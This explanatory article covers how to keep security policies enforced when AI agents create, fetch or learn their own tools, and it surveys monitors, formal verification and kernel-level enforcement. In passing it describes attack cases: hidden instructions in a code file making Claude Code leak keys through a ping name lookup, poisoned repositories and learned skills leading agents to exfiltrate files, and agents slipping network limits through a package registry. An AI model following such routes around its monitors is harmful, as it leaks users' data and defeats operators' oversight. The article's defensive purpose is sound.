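# Verifying that security policies stay enforced when AI agents create their own tools

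## What changes when an agent writes its own tools

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that turns the model's requests into actions. The model writes a request as text, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. The available actions depend on the agent's tools, which are pieces of code the harness can run, such as one that opens a file or one that sends data to a website. To judge whether an agent is safe to use, someone can therefore read its tools before switching it on and work out what they could do. But some newer agents write more tools while they work, or fetch them from elsewhere, and the earlier check doesn't cover those. The problem is how to keep good evidence that the agent's security rules still hold after its tools change.

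### Policies, trusted parts and the reference monitor

A security policy is a rule that separates permitted from forbidden behaviour of the whole system, for example "customer records must not reach the internet". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, treats a policy as a set of constraints on actions and information flows, set by an authorised user, administrator or developer. Text the agent reads on a web page cannot loosen these constraints. Only effects, meaning actions that reach outside the program, such as reading a file or sending data, can break a policy. A model's request for a forbidden upload does not break the policy if the harness blocks it.

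The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for any such claim to hold. In the position paper, it contains the operating system, the sandbox that confines the agent, the policy itself and the component that checks actions. The model is deliberately excluded because the security argument should hold even if the model is hostile. Lists for real systems are longer. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (a harness with its supporting services) for agents that change after deployment. Its trusted base includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system, the outside services that carry out actions, and the human operator when they approve a request. It also includes the bundled graphical interface and its dependencies if the operator turns that interface on. Zhang trusts neither the model's output nor any agent-generated code to enforce a policy.

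The component that checks actions has long been called a reference monitor. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The hard case was a malicious insider with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, proposed a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The report required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

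Anderson argued that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. His example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that check off. The supervisor was too large to count as part of the monitor, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, more than anyone could analyse completely.

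An agent that writes its own tools is in much the same position as the Air Force's malicious user, even if the agent has no bad intent, because in both cases a source that nobody has vetted is adding new programs to a running machine.

### How a tool set grows

A module is any tool, skill, plugin, dependency or child agent that joins an agent while it is running. Agents have made their own modules since at least 2023. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Voyager, a 2023 system that stored what it learned from its successful runs as program code, and *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) cites other work from that year on tool creation. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and describes the field as moving from one-off skill creation to automated evolution, in which evaluation results drive the next revision.

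The simplest way for an agent to gain new abilities is to write code. In Agent libOS, the model can write a TypeScript program during a run, register it as a tool, and then call it like any other tool.

A skill is a saved procedure made up of written instructions, usually in a text file, and often scripts. Activating a skill adds the instructions to the model's context and makes the scripts available to the agent. A person may have written the skill, or the agent may have written it based on a task it just finished. Skills are hard to check because they are partly prose, and the effect of that prose depends on how the model interprets it.

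An agent can also connect to a tool server, a program that offers tools through a common protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One connection can add many tools. Some servers run on another company's machines, where the agent's operator cannot see the code. Others start as ordinary programs on the agent's machine. Zhang notes that these run as native code under the host's account, so they can do anything that account can do.

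New code often needs dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that the agent installs from a public registry, and those packages have dependencies of their own. A registry can also give agents a way around network restrictions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents used a shared package registry to do this.

Lastly, an agent can start a child agent with its own instructions and tools, and give it part of the job. Agent libOS also lets an agent save its current state as an image from which later agents start, so a module can remain available after the run that produced it ends. All these routes expand what the agent can request. Depending on the design, they may also expand what it can do, which Zhang aimed to prevent.

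### How often agent-made tools are unsafe

Several groups have measured this, and they do not all mean the same thing by "unsafe".

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it and keep the tool. The second looked like the same job but could contain a trap, such as an archive entry whose path leads out of the folder to a system file. They built 25 such pairs, each around a different type of vulnerability, and ran them on eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight, also judged what happened in the second task. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, and GPT-4o had the highest, 76%, which corresponds to the "over 76%" in the paper's introduction. The team chose every case to expose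 a weakness, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Averaged over the eight models, the tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. A perfect review of each new tool's code would therefore have left nearly half of the failures in place. One of the team's hand-made cases shows how a tool can fail when an agent reuses it on a different kind of data. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as name and phone number. It later ran the same tool on medical data, where the tool left in age and postal code, which can be enough to identify a patient.

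Agents did worse when they fetched code than when they wrote it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, 371 samples in all, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, 7.28% of the time, and two other models refused 0.27% of the time. When instructed to assess the project's safety first and decline if it found a danger, Qwen3-235B refused 69% of the time, but it still accepted close to a third of the poisoned projects.

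Warning an agent in its prompt about security flaws does not reliably keep them out of the tools it writes. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to detect risky actions by agents. The prompt listed ten classes of weakness to avoid, including command injection and copying sensitive data into log files. Four security researchers from outside the project inspected 120 of the resulting tools for each of three benchmarks and found 32, 29 and 25 of them vulnerable, about a quarter overall. After an auditing model had reviewed and repaired the tools in up to three rounds, the researchers found 10, 9 and 7 vulnerable tools in fresh samples of 120. The automatic audit removed most of the flaws, but too many remained for anyone who needs a guarantee.

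Chen and colleagues checked skills that agents had learned on a benchmark of web tasks with explicit safety policies, and counted how many broke a policy. Of the 16 skills from ASI, a method that learns from successful runs, 12 did. So did 17 of the 39 from SkillWeaver, in which the agent sets its own practice tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute these violations to treating success as proof of quality. If a run reaches its goal through an unsafe step, that step becomes part of the skill. Their own method also learns from failures and detected risks, and attaches conditions to each skill, such as confirming the user's consent before submitting data. One of its 46 skills broke a policy. The counts are small, and Chen and colleagues were comparing their own method with others, but such a wide gap suggests that the violation rate depends heavily on how an agent learns.

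An unsafe skill does no harm until a later task uses it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces skills from their creation to their later use. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares work. The user wants the hook to send local configuration files to a team address, and asks the agent to keep it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, a request for "the standard hooks" leads the agent to write one that posts the file `.env.local` to an outside address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

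To measure this, they ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated blocks of malicious tasks with blocks of related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks they wiped every file and conversation and kept only the skill library, so any change in behaviour had to come through the library. They tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and several methods of learning skills. Every combination saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 went on to do harm there. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the differences come from the harnesses and the learning methods.

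It is less clear how far this carries over to an agent without an attacker. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, and replacing them with harmless ones cut mean harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in a separate test on two of the combinations, harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks and rose to 35.3% with three.

### Why earlier evidence lapses

Suppose an agent prepares reports for a small company. It may read and write files in one project folder and upload to one host, the company's reporting server. The folder also contains `customers.csv`, and the policy forbids sending that file's contents anywhere else, including to the reporting server.

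At the start the agent has three tools. One reads a file from the folder, one writes a file to it, and one sends the reporting host text that the model supplies. The policy does not forbid reading `customers.csv`, but for simplicity the developer made the reading tool refuse that file. A reviewer can now give a short, correct proof that the file's contents cannot be uploaded. No tool returns the contents to the model, and the upload tool sends only what the model supplies. The model cannot supply contents it has never received, so the upload tool cannot send them.

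Then the user asks for a summary every Friday, and the agent writes a fourth tool, `weekly_summary`, which reads the files in the folder and posts a summary to the reporting host. It opens every file directly, including `customers.csv`, because the check that blocks that file is in the reading tool, which `weekly_summary` never calls. The summary quotes the first few rows of each table, so it sends a few names and addresses to the reporting host without anyone having attacked the system. The agent is allowed both to read the folder and to contact the host.

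The reviewer made no mistake. The proof showed that an agent with three tools follows the policy, and that is still true, but the agent now running has a fourth tool that the proof doesn't cover. A good record with the earlier tools is weak evidence that the new one is safe, because a developer wrote those and the model wrote this one. The new tool also has to be safe in combination with the old ones. With *n* tools, there are *n*² ways to run two in sequence, including the same tool twice, so adding a tool to the original three creates 2*n* + 1 = 7 new sequences.

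Older permission systems mostly governed static code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of Android, where a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, selects the permissions it needs and presents them to the user at installation. Agents compose tools as they run, so nobody can list in advance the code that a policy will have to govern.

A new tool can also invalidate the evidence about existing ones. The agent is allowed to write to the project folder, so if the harness keeps its tools there, `weekly_summary` could overwrite the reading tool. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) addresses the same danger for skills with a rule that a skill cannot change once an agent has loaded it for a session. A human must decide on any attempted edit, and an edited skill must pass verification again before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could load a verified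 skill, rewrite it in place, and keep using it with its verified label.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the lapse automatic. Each agent holds a certificate containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the list of its tools and their code. While the agent runs, the system computes the fingerprint again and permits access only if

*H*(now) = *H*(certified).

Any change to the tool set cuts off access. This is reasonable because the change makes old evidence unreliable, but it supplies no new evidence, and an agent that wrote a tool a day would lose access every day until someone recertified it. The fingerprint also misses some changes. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description (name, version and interface), so the supplier could change the code without changing the fingerprint. It also deliberately omits the agent's memory, which is reasonable for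 a record of what an agent can do but not for evidence of how it behaves. When Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from its own earlier tasks, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with the same underlying model.

Anderson's panel had to plan for users who could run any program they liked, and none of its three requirements for a monitor refers to a list of known programs. A monitor that met them, placed where data leave the machine, would have had to treat `weekly_summary` the same way as the three tools the reviewer had read.

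## State the policy as a claim that covers tools not yet written

The reviewer's proof about the reporting agent stopped applying because it covered only three tools. A statement about effects, such as "No upload happens after the agent has read `customers.csv`", names no tools, so its meaning stays the same when the agent has a fourth. Whether anyone can enforce it on code that nobody has read depends on what kind of statement it is.

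### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a mechanism has information about the steps so far and the step about to happen, but not about later steps or what the program would have done with different input.

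Because the monitor sees only one run, it can only enforce a policy that judges each run by itself. Write Π for the set of runs a system can produce. The policy *P* must then have the form

*P*(Π) is true exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ in Π,

where *p* is a test on a single run. Schneider calls a policy of this form a property. The monitor also can't look ahead, so it can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make it good. Every run that breaks the policy must therefore contain a point after which no continuation could repair it. A property with this feature is a safety property, and the usual informal version is that nothing bad ever happens.

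Access control is a safety property because no later step can undo a forbidden operation. "Every user eventually gets the printer" is not a safety property, because the printer may still come free however long a user has waited. Adding a ten-second deadline makes it one, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Every policy a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but as this example shows, a monitor can't enforce every safety property.

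Schneider writes these policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, one or more of them starting states, the kinds of step it can observe, and a transition function that uses the current state and step to determine the next state. If there is no next state, the monitor stops the program. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which is close to the policy the reporting agent needs.

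Halting a whole agent over one bad request is drastic. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also change what a program does. Its edit automaton can suppress or insert actions. To enforce a policy in the paper's sense, the monitor must ensure that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it.

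An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions and release them once the series is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction. This lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually write an audit record". A monitor that can only halt would have to stop a run that was about to write its record, whereas an edit automaton can hold the actions until the run writes it.

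It can only do this with actions that can be delayed. A monitor can't hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. An agent's uploads have the same problem whenever the next step depends on the server's response. The main practical use for agents is simpler. The monitor replaces a forbidden call with an error message, and the model can try something else.

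### Leaks and unread code

The company's written policy forbids sending the contents of `customers.csv` anywhere. Taken strictly, this is noninterference, the requirement that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the secret. Changing only the customer file must not change which uploads are possible.

Suppose the agent uploads the sentence "no complaints this week". If it would have sent that sentence whatever the file contained, it leaked nothing. If a different file would have led it to send "three complaints", the sentence reveals something about the customers. The trace, the ordered record of the run's actions, is the same in both cases.

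A small example shows that no test on single runs can settle this. Let the secret be one bit and the upload one bit. A system that picks the upload at random has four possible runs, written here as (secret, upload):

(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1).

The harmless system's uploads reveal nothing about the secret. A system that copies the secret into the upload reveals it completely, and its only runs are (0,0) and (1,1). Both are also runs of the harmless system, so any test that checks one run at a time and accepts the harmless system must also accept the leaking one. Noninterference is therefore not a property in Schneider's sense, and no monitor enforces exactly that policy. Monitors that prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy, as Schneider notes, so they also refuse some harmless runs.

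Reading a tool's code before it runs does not fully avoid the problem, even though the code determines all its possible runs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. It shows that no program can answer such a question correctly for every program.

No program can correctly decide, for every possible tool, whether it will break a policy against uploading the customer file. A tool could run any program *Q* that has no effects of its own and then upload the file. This tool breaks the policy exactly when *Q* finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any such *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Ligatti and colleagues cite a matching result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that analysis before the run can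 enforce only those policies that a program can always decide from the code.

Every automatic code checker therefore makes mistakes on some tools or fails to give an answer. A sound checker never misses a violation of the kind it covers, but as a result it rejects some harmless tools. The theorem doesn't apply to a monitor, because a monitor acts only when the tool tries to upload and doesn't have to predict whether it will.

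### An automaton for the reporting agent

The reporting agent's policy needs two states, and the agent starts in the one called "clean". "Upload" here means any transfer of data off the machine.

| State | Agent reads `customers.csv` | Agent uploads | Any other permitted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | allow; move to "has read customer data" | allow | allow |
| has read customer data | allow | refuse | allow |

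When `weekly_summary` opens the customer file, the monitor moves to the state "has read customer data". When the tool tries to post its summary, the monitor blocks the post. Nobody had to read the tool's code or know that it existed. The user gets no report that Friday, and the agent has to write a version of the tool that skips the file and run it from a clean start.

This rule is stricter than noninterference and implies it. Uploads the agent makes before first reading the file can't depend on the file's contents, and it makes no uploads after that. So with all other inputs fixed, the possible uploads are the same whatever the file contains.

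The argument depends on two conditions. Reading the file must be the only way to learn its contents, so a search index built from the file must be treated as the file. The state must also last as long as anything the agent can save. Otherwise the agent could read `customers.csv` on Monday, write some names into `notes.txt`, and upload the notes on Tuesday in a new run whose state has been reset. A child agent must inherit its parent's state for the same reason.

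Under this rule, reading the customer file once blocks every later upload, even a report on office supplies. Information-flow labels allow a more precise rule because they mark individual pieces of data and follow them from tool to tool.

### The four claims behind "the policy is enforced"

An operator who says that the agent's policy is enforced is making four claims:

1. Every effect passes the monitor.
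2. The monitor's decisions match the policy.
3. Each module has only the effects it declares.
4. Modules used in combination stay within the policy.

To claim that every effect passes the monitor, you have to know every way an effect can happen. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the automaton's "send" step has to include them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case where one was missed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which tests whether another machine is reachable. `ping` first looks up that machine's name with a name server. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the name, so that the lookup sent them to the attacker without human approval.

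The monitor's decisions match the policy only if its program implements the table above and no module can write to the monitor's state. This is a claim about a small piece of fixed code, so people can test it thoroughly or prove it.

These two claims are enough for a policy written as an automaton over effects. If every read and upload passes through the monitor and the monitor follows the table, the policy holds whatever the tools contain. The claims about modules matter for effects the monitor can't observe. When the agent calls a tool server on another company's machine, for example, the monitor can observe the outgoing request but not what the server does with the data. The operator then depends on the effects the server's supplier declares and any evidence supporting that declaration.

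Declarations also help when a module first arrives. If `weekly_summary` declares that it reads the whole folder and uploads to the reporting host, the operator can reject it on the day the agent writes it, instead of finding out on Friday that the report failed.

Combinations of tools need their own claim because two modules can each keep to their declarations and still break the policy together. One tool may read the customer file, another may upload text, and the model can pass the first tool's output to the second. The two-state automaton catches this because it has a single memory for all the tools. A monitor with no memory of earlier calls would allow both.

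Policies combine more easily than tools do. Schneider shows that monitors running side by side together enforce all their policies. So the operator can add another automaton that limits uploads to the reporting host without invalidating the argument about customer data.

### Induction over added modules

The proof for the agent with three tools went through the tools one by one. A proof that covers future tools has to go through the kinds of step the system can take. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. For the reporting agent, the invariant *I* has four parts:

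- A module can cause an effect only by asking the monitor.
- No module can change the monitor or its state.
- If the agent has read customer data, the monitor is in the state "has read customer data".
- No upload has followed such a read.

If *s*₀ is the state of the whole system at the start, the proof has to establish

*I*(*s*₀), and for every permitted step from *s* to *s*′, if *I*(*s*) then *I*(*s*′).

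At the start, the agent has three tools confined to a sandbox, it has read nothing, and *I* is true. From there the system can take three kinds of step.

A module may compute something without causing an effect. No part of *I* changes.

When a module requests an effect, the monitor looks it up in its table. A read of the customer file moves the monitor to the state "has read customer data", and the monitor allows an upload only in the state "clean", so *I* is still true afterwards.

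If the agent adds a module, the harness puts the new code into the same sandbox. The monitor is still the only way out, so *I* is still true.

By induction, *I* holds after any number of steps in any order. The case for requested effects doesn't depend on which module made the request or who wrote the module, so the proof covers `weekly_summary` and every tool written after it. It also covers every sequence of tool runs, without having to list them.

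Schneider's paper offers a precedent in an automaton that enforces access control in a system where users and objects can be added. Its state includes the current users, objects and rights, and the monitor checks the steps that create a user or grant a right as it checks any other. A user can grant rights over an object only while holding the control right for it, and this rule also applies to users created after it was written. Schneider sees no value in forcing a distinction between changes to the security settings and ordinary accesses. For an agent, this suggests making "add a module" an event that the monitor checks and can block.

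The induction is weakest at the step that adds a module, because that step must do no more than the proof assumes. Adding a tool server that runs with the host account's full rights creates an exit that the monitor doesn't guard, which makes the first part of *I* false. The same happens if a package runs an installation script outside the sandbox. The operator has to block such steps or extend the monitor to cover them, and extending the monitor requires redoing the proof.

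### Searching for a case the rules allow by mistake

So far the monitor's rules have been simple enough to check by reading them. An airline's rules for changes and refunds are too complex for that, and proving that the monitor follows them is of little use if the rules themselves permit something the airline meant to forbid.

A solver can search for such mistakes. It takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make the formula true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or proves that no such values exist, in which case it is unsatisfiable. To check a set of rules against a requirement, one asks the solver for a case *x* that the rules allow and the requirement forbids:

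Allowed(*x*) ∧ ¬Requirement(*x*).

Suppose the reporting agent's rule is "allow an upload if the destination is the reporting host", and the requirement is that no upload follows a read of customer data. The solver returns a counterexample in which the destination is the reporting host and the state is "has read customer data". `weekly_summary` did this, but the solver finds the case without anyone having to think of such a tool. If the developer adds "and the state is clean" to the rule, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, which proves that the requirement holds for every combination of values in the model, whichever tool makes the call.

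Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, built an enforcement system for agents around this kind of search. They describe every tool call by a fixed list of records, each with a small number of possible values, such as whether the call sends data out, where an argument came from, and whether the user still has to approve something. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and earlier failures. A solver called Z3 then looks for a combination of records *r* and a verdict *v* such that

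∃ *r*, *v*: Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*).

Domain(*r*) means that the records *r* have legal values, Policy(*r*, *v*) means that the rules give verdict *v* for those records, and Assertion is a security requirement fixed in advance. If the solver finds a solution, the rules go back for revision. The rules go into use only when every search returns unsatisfiable and an administrator has confirmed them. A simple program then applies them to each call without the solver. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that include attacks through text the agent reads, ActGov lowered the attackers' success rate while the agents still completed their tasks.

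Since the rules refer to records rather than particular tools, the proof carries over to a new tool as long as the records describe its calls correctly. But some records, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, require a language model to interpret text. If the model fills in the wrong value, the monitor applies the rules correctly to an inaccurate description of the call. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot alter the tool descriptions. An agent that writes its own tool will usually write the description too, so someone or something outside the agent would have to determine whether the tool sends data out.

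### Turning written policies into rules

Organisations write their policies in prose, and somebody has to translate them into rules that software can enforce. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the errors a language model makes in this translation. Their compiler gives the model one clause at a time, and the model picks a condition from a fixed vocabulary and names the tools it applies to. The model works through the whole policy five times, and the compiler keeps what the majority of attempts agree on. Everything else is ordinary code, including the gate that checks each tool call at run time. They tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

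The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was logged in, including the two tools that look a user up by email or by name and postcode. Those two tools were the only way to log in, so no user could have logged in. NOMOS catches this with a table that lists the tools that can make each condition true. If a rule blocks a tool that its own condition depends on, the compiler removes that tool from the rule.

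Other candidate rules required the customer's confirmation before a lookup, tested an argument that the tool doesn't have, or required a login in the airline system, which has no login tool. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 airline candidates and 13% of the 53 retail ones. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A frontier model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a stronger translator doesn't remove the need for checks. The deadlock check looks at one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other.

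Checks of this kind examine a rule's form but not whether its meaning is right. During development, the compiler processed a telecom policy that required checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate, yet it passed every check of form. Yu and colleagues detected the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

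On the clauses it covered, the finished gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, as measured with separate hand-written rules. The airline agent also made about a third as many changes, 116 instead of 353, but did not complete fewer tasks.

NOMOS has a different gap when an agent writes its own tools. Each rule lists the tools it guards, so the gate would let through `weekly_summary`, which was created after the rules were compiled and isn't on any list. Rules like these need recompiling whenever the tool set changes, unless they refer to tools' effects instead of listing the tools.

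*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver while the agent runs. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and the solver checks whether the rules, the facts and the condition for permitting the call can all hold at once. If they can, the call goes ahead; if they can't, the checker blocks it and returns the conflicting rules to the agent.

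They needed four attempts to translate the benchmark's airline policy. A model prompted to write the formulas directly produced syntax errors and incomplete rules. Feeding the solver's error messages back to it fixed the syntax, but the result left out many essential constraints. A commercial tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) produced about 600 lines that covered some 95% of the policy, according to a language model acting as judge. That version still let through cancellations that the airline forbids. It contained the rule

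booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed,

which is true but has no bearing on older bookings. The solver was free to set "cancellation allowed" to true for those, and it did. The repair is to state that cancellation is allowed if *and only if* one of the listed conditions holds.

The same omission would be less dangerous in a search for counterexamples, where a solution indicates a violation and a missing constraint tends to produce a false alarm that someone investigates. This checker treats a solution as permission, so a missing constraint lets through anything that only that constraint would have blocked.

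Winston and colleagues fixed the remaining gaps they found with extra instructions and manual work. With the checker in place, 29% of the agent's state-changing calls were invalid, down from about half, but the agent also made slightly fewer correct ones. Part of the manual work was running the benchmark and repairing the rules that failed, so the result on unfamiliar tasks could be worse. New tools are a problem here too, because an expert has to write down which facts the solver needs for each tool.

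In December 2026 AWS opened a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service that applies the same ideas. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Enforcement happens outside the harness, where the agent can't alter it.

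Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations until a team allows them, which blocks a new tool server that nobody has approved. It would not stop `weekly_summary` if that tool ran as ordinary code in the agent's sandbox, because the tool uses only a folder and a host that the team has already approved. Stopping it requires a rule that restricts uploads based on what was read.

The proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, as Shawn Bice of AWS says in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch. The logic can prove that the agent cannot break a rule as modelled, but misinterpretation can happen earlier, when an AI model turns the company's documents into that rule. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, therefore overstates the guarantee when he says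 in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation".

### When the formal rule misstates the written one

If the translation is wrong, all four claims can be true and the system will reliably enforce the wrong rule. For example, an airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled NOMOS rule blocked both. It passed every check of form, and replaying old conversations did not expose the error. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used as a reference contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it either. It was found only when another model reviewed a sample of refused calls against the full policy.

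A missing rule can go unnoticed, unlike one that is too strict, which customers notice. Of the 40 violations the retail gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself.

A policy written in prose is sometimes ambiguous. The airline policy, for example, requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The unguarded agent broke this policy in 66.3% of its state-changing calls if every change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers several changes announced together. A solver can't determine which reading is intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists checking that a policy captures people's intent as an open research problem.

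A translation can also be faithful to a badly worded policy. When Amazon announced an earlier policy feature for agents in December 2025, its example was a rule that blocks refunds of more than $1,000. A solver could prove that the rule blocks every larger refund, but an agent could still pay the same customer $600 twice. Whether that is a violation depends on whether the company meant to limit each refund or the total.

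Schneider says this gap is familiar in software engineering, and recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, or running it on particular scenarios, and comparing the results with what people meant. For the reporting agent, one scenario exposes a fault. The written policy protects the customers' data, but the automaton checks for only one file name. If an employee has left a copy in the folder as `customers_old.csv`, the agent can read it and upload every row while the automaton stays in the state "clean".

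## Enforce the policy below the level of tools

The automaton for the reporting agent refuses uploads once the agent has read `customers.csv`, but a check has to report each read and upload to it. That check can go in two main places. A gate between the harness and its tools receives every tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. A monitor further down receives system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system's kernel when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the check's location determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

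### What a gate on tool calls can check

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial gate that sits between an agent and the remote tools it calls and blocks any call that no rule permits. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as requiring an order of at least 50 items for a bulk discount. A program derives the vocabulary for these rules from the tools' descriptions.

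Such rules suit business policies. A gate can distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one, and it can combine the model's arguments with facts the model can't alter, such as the customer's tier in a login token.

New tools are harder to control. If `weekly_summary` has to pass through the gate, the gate blocks it until someone writes a rule for it. That rule may have little to check, because the call `weekly_summary()` has no arguments and is the same whether or not the code opens `customers.csv`. The agent might instead run the tool as a script, using a general command tool that the gate already permits. The gate then receives only the text `python weekly_summary.py`.

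Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured how much this matters by giving a programming agent an extra tool that did what its description promised and also carried out an attack. One such tool, `validate_patch`, checked a code change and silently deleted a system file of group passwords. They tested 85 attack goals. Against AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks tool calls with hand-written rules, 89% of the attacks succeeded. The rest failed only because AgentSpec had blocked so much harmless work that the agent never reached the malicious tool. Against their own system, which intercepts system calls, 7% succeeded.

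### What system calls add

The harness may not be able to tell what a tool does, but the tool must make a system call to the kernel to delete a file. *ClawLess* (2026), which also enforces policy at this level, notes that the system-call interface is now very stable. A rule about opening `customers.csv` therefore doesn't go out of date when the agent writes another tool.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ActPlane, a kernel monitor, on 38 rules from real software projects, such as "run the tests before committing". They prepared 114 runs in which an agent broke a rule directly, through a script, or through a file with a harmless-looking entry point. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three kinds of check on tool calls detected 34–40% and missed nearly all the indirect ones. Many of ActPlane's misses came from rules that a language model had translated too narrowly. After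 one round of corrections, it detected 95%. The monitor slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%.

The monitor should also explain its refusals to the agent. When ActPlane's denials named the broken rule and how to satisfy it, agents went on to comply after 98% of detections, compared with 31% when the denials were generic.

The monitor has to allow or block an operation before the kernel performs it. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentSentinel, which watches events and kills the offending program afterwards. In the `validate_patch` case it identified the deletion, but the file was already gone. The same happened in 23 other attacks.

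After intercepting a system call, the system must still decide whether to allow it. Joos and Pradel's system uses a fixed list to decide most calls and passes the rest, on average 7.8 out of 28,167 decisions per task, to a language model. Across the four kinds of attack they tried, 10.6% of attacks still succeeded, mostly through steps that look innocent in isolation, such as reading a configuration file. When the system refused all calls outside the list instead of passing them to the model, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks instead of 73%.

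At this level, a network connection appears as a numerical address and a port, with encrypted contents, so installing a package and stealing a file can look identical. Joos and Pradel therefore force all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can read their full web addresses and contents. A kernel monitor also can't determine the size of a refund, so a company with rules about refunds still needs a gate on tool calls.

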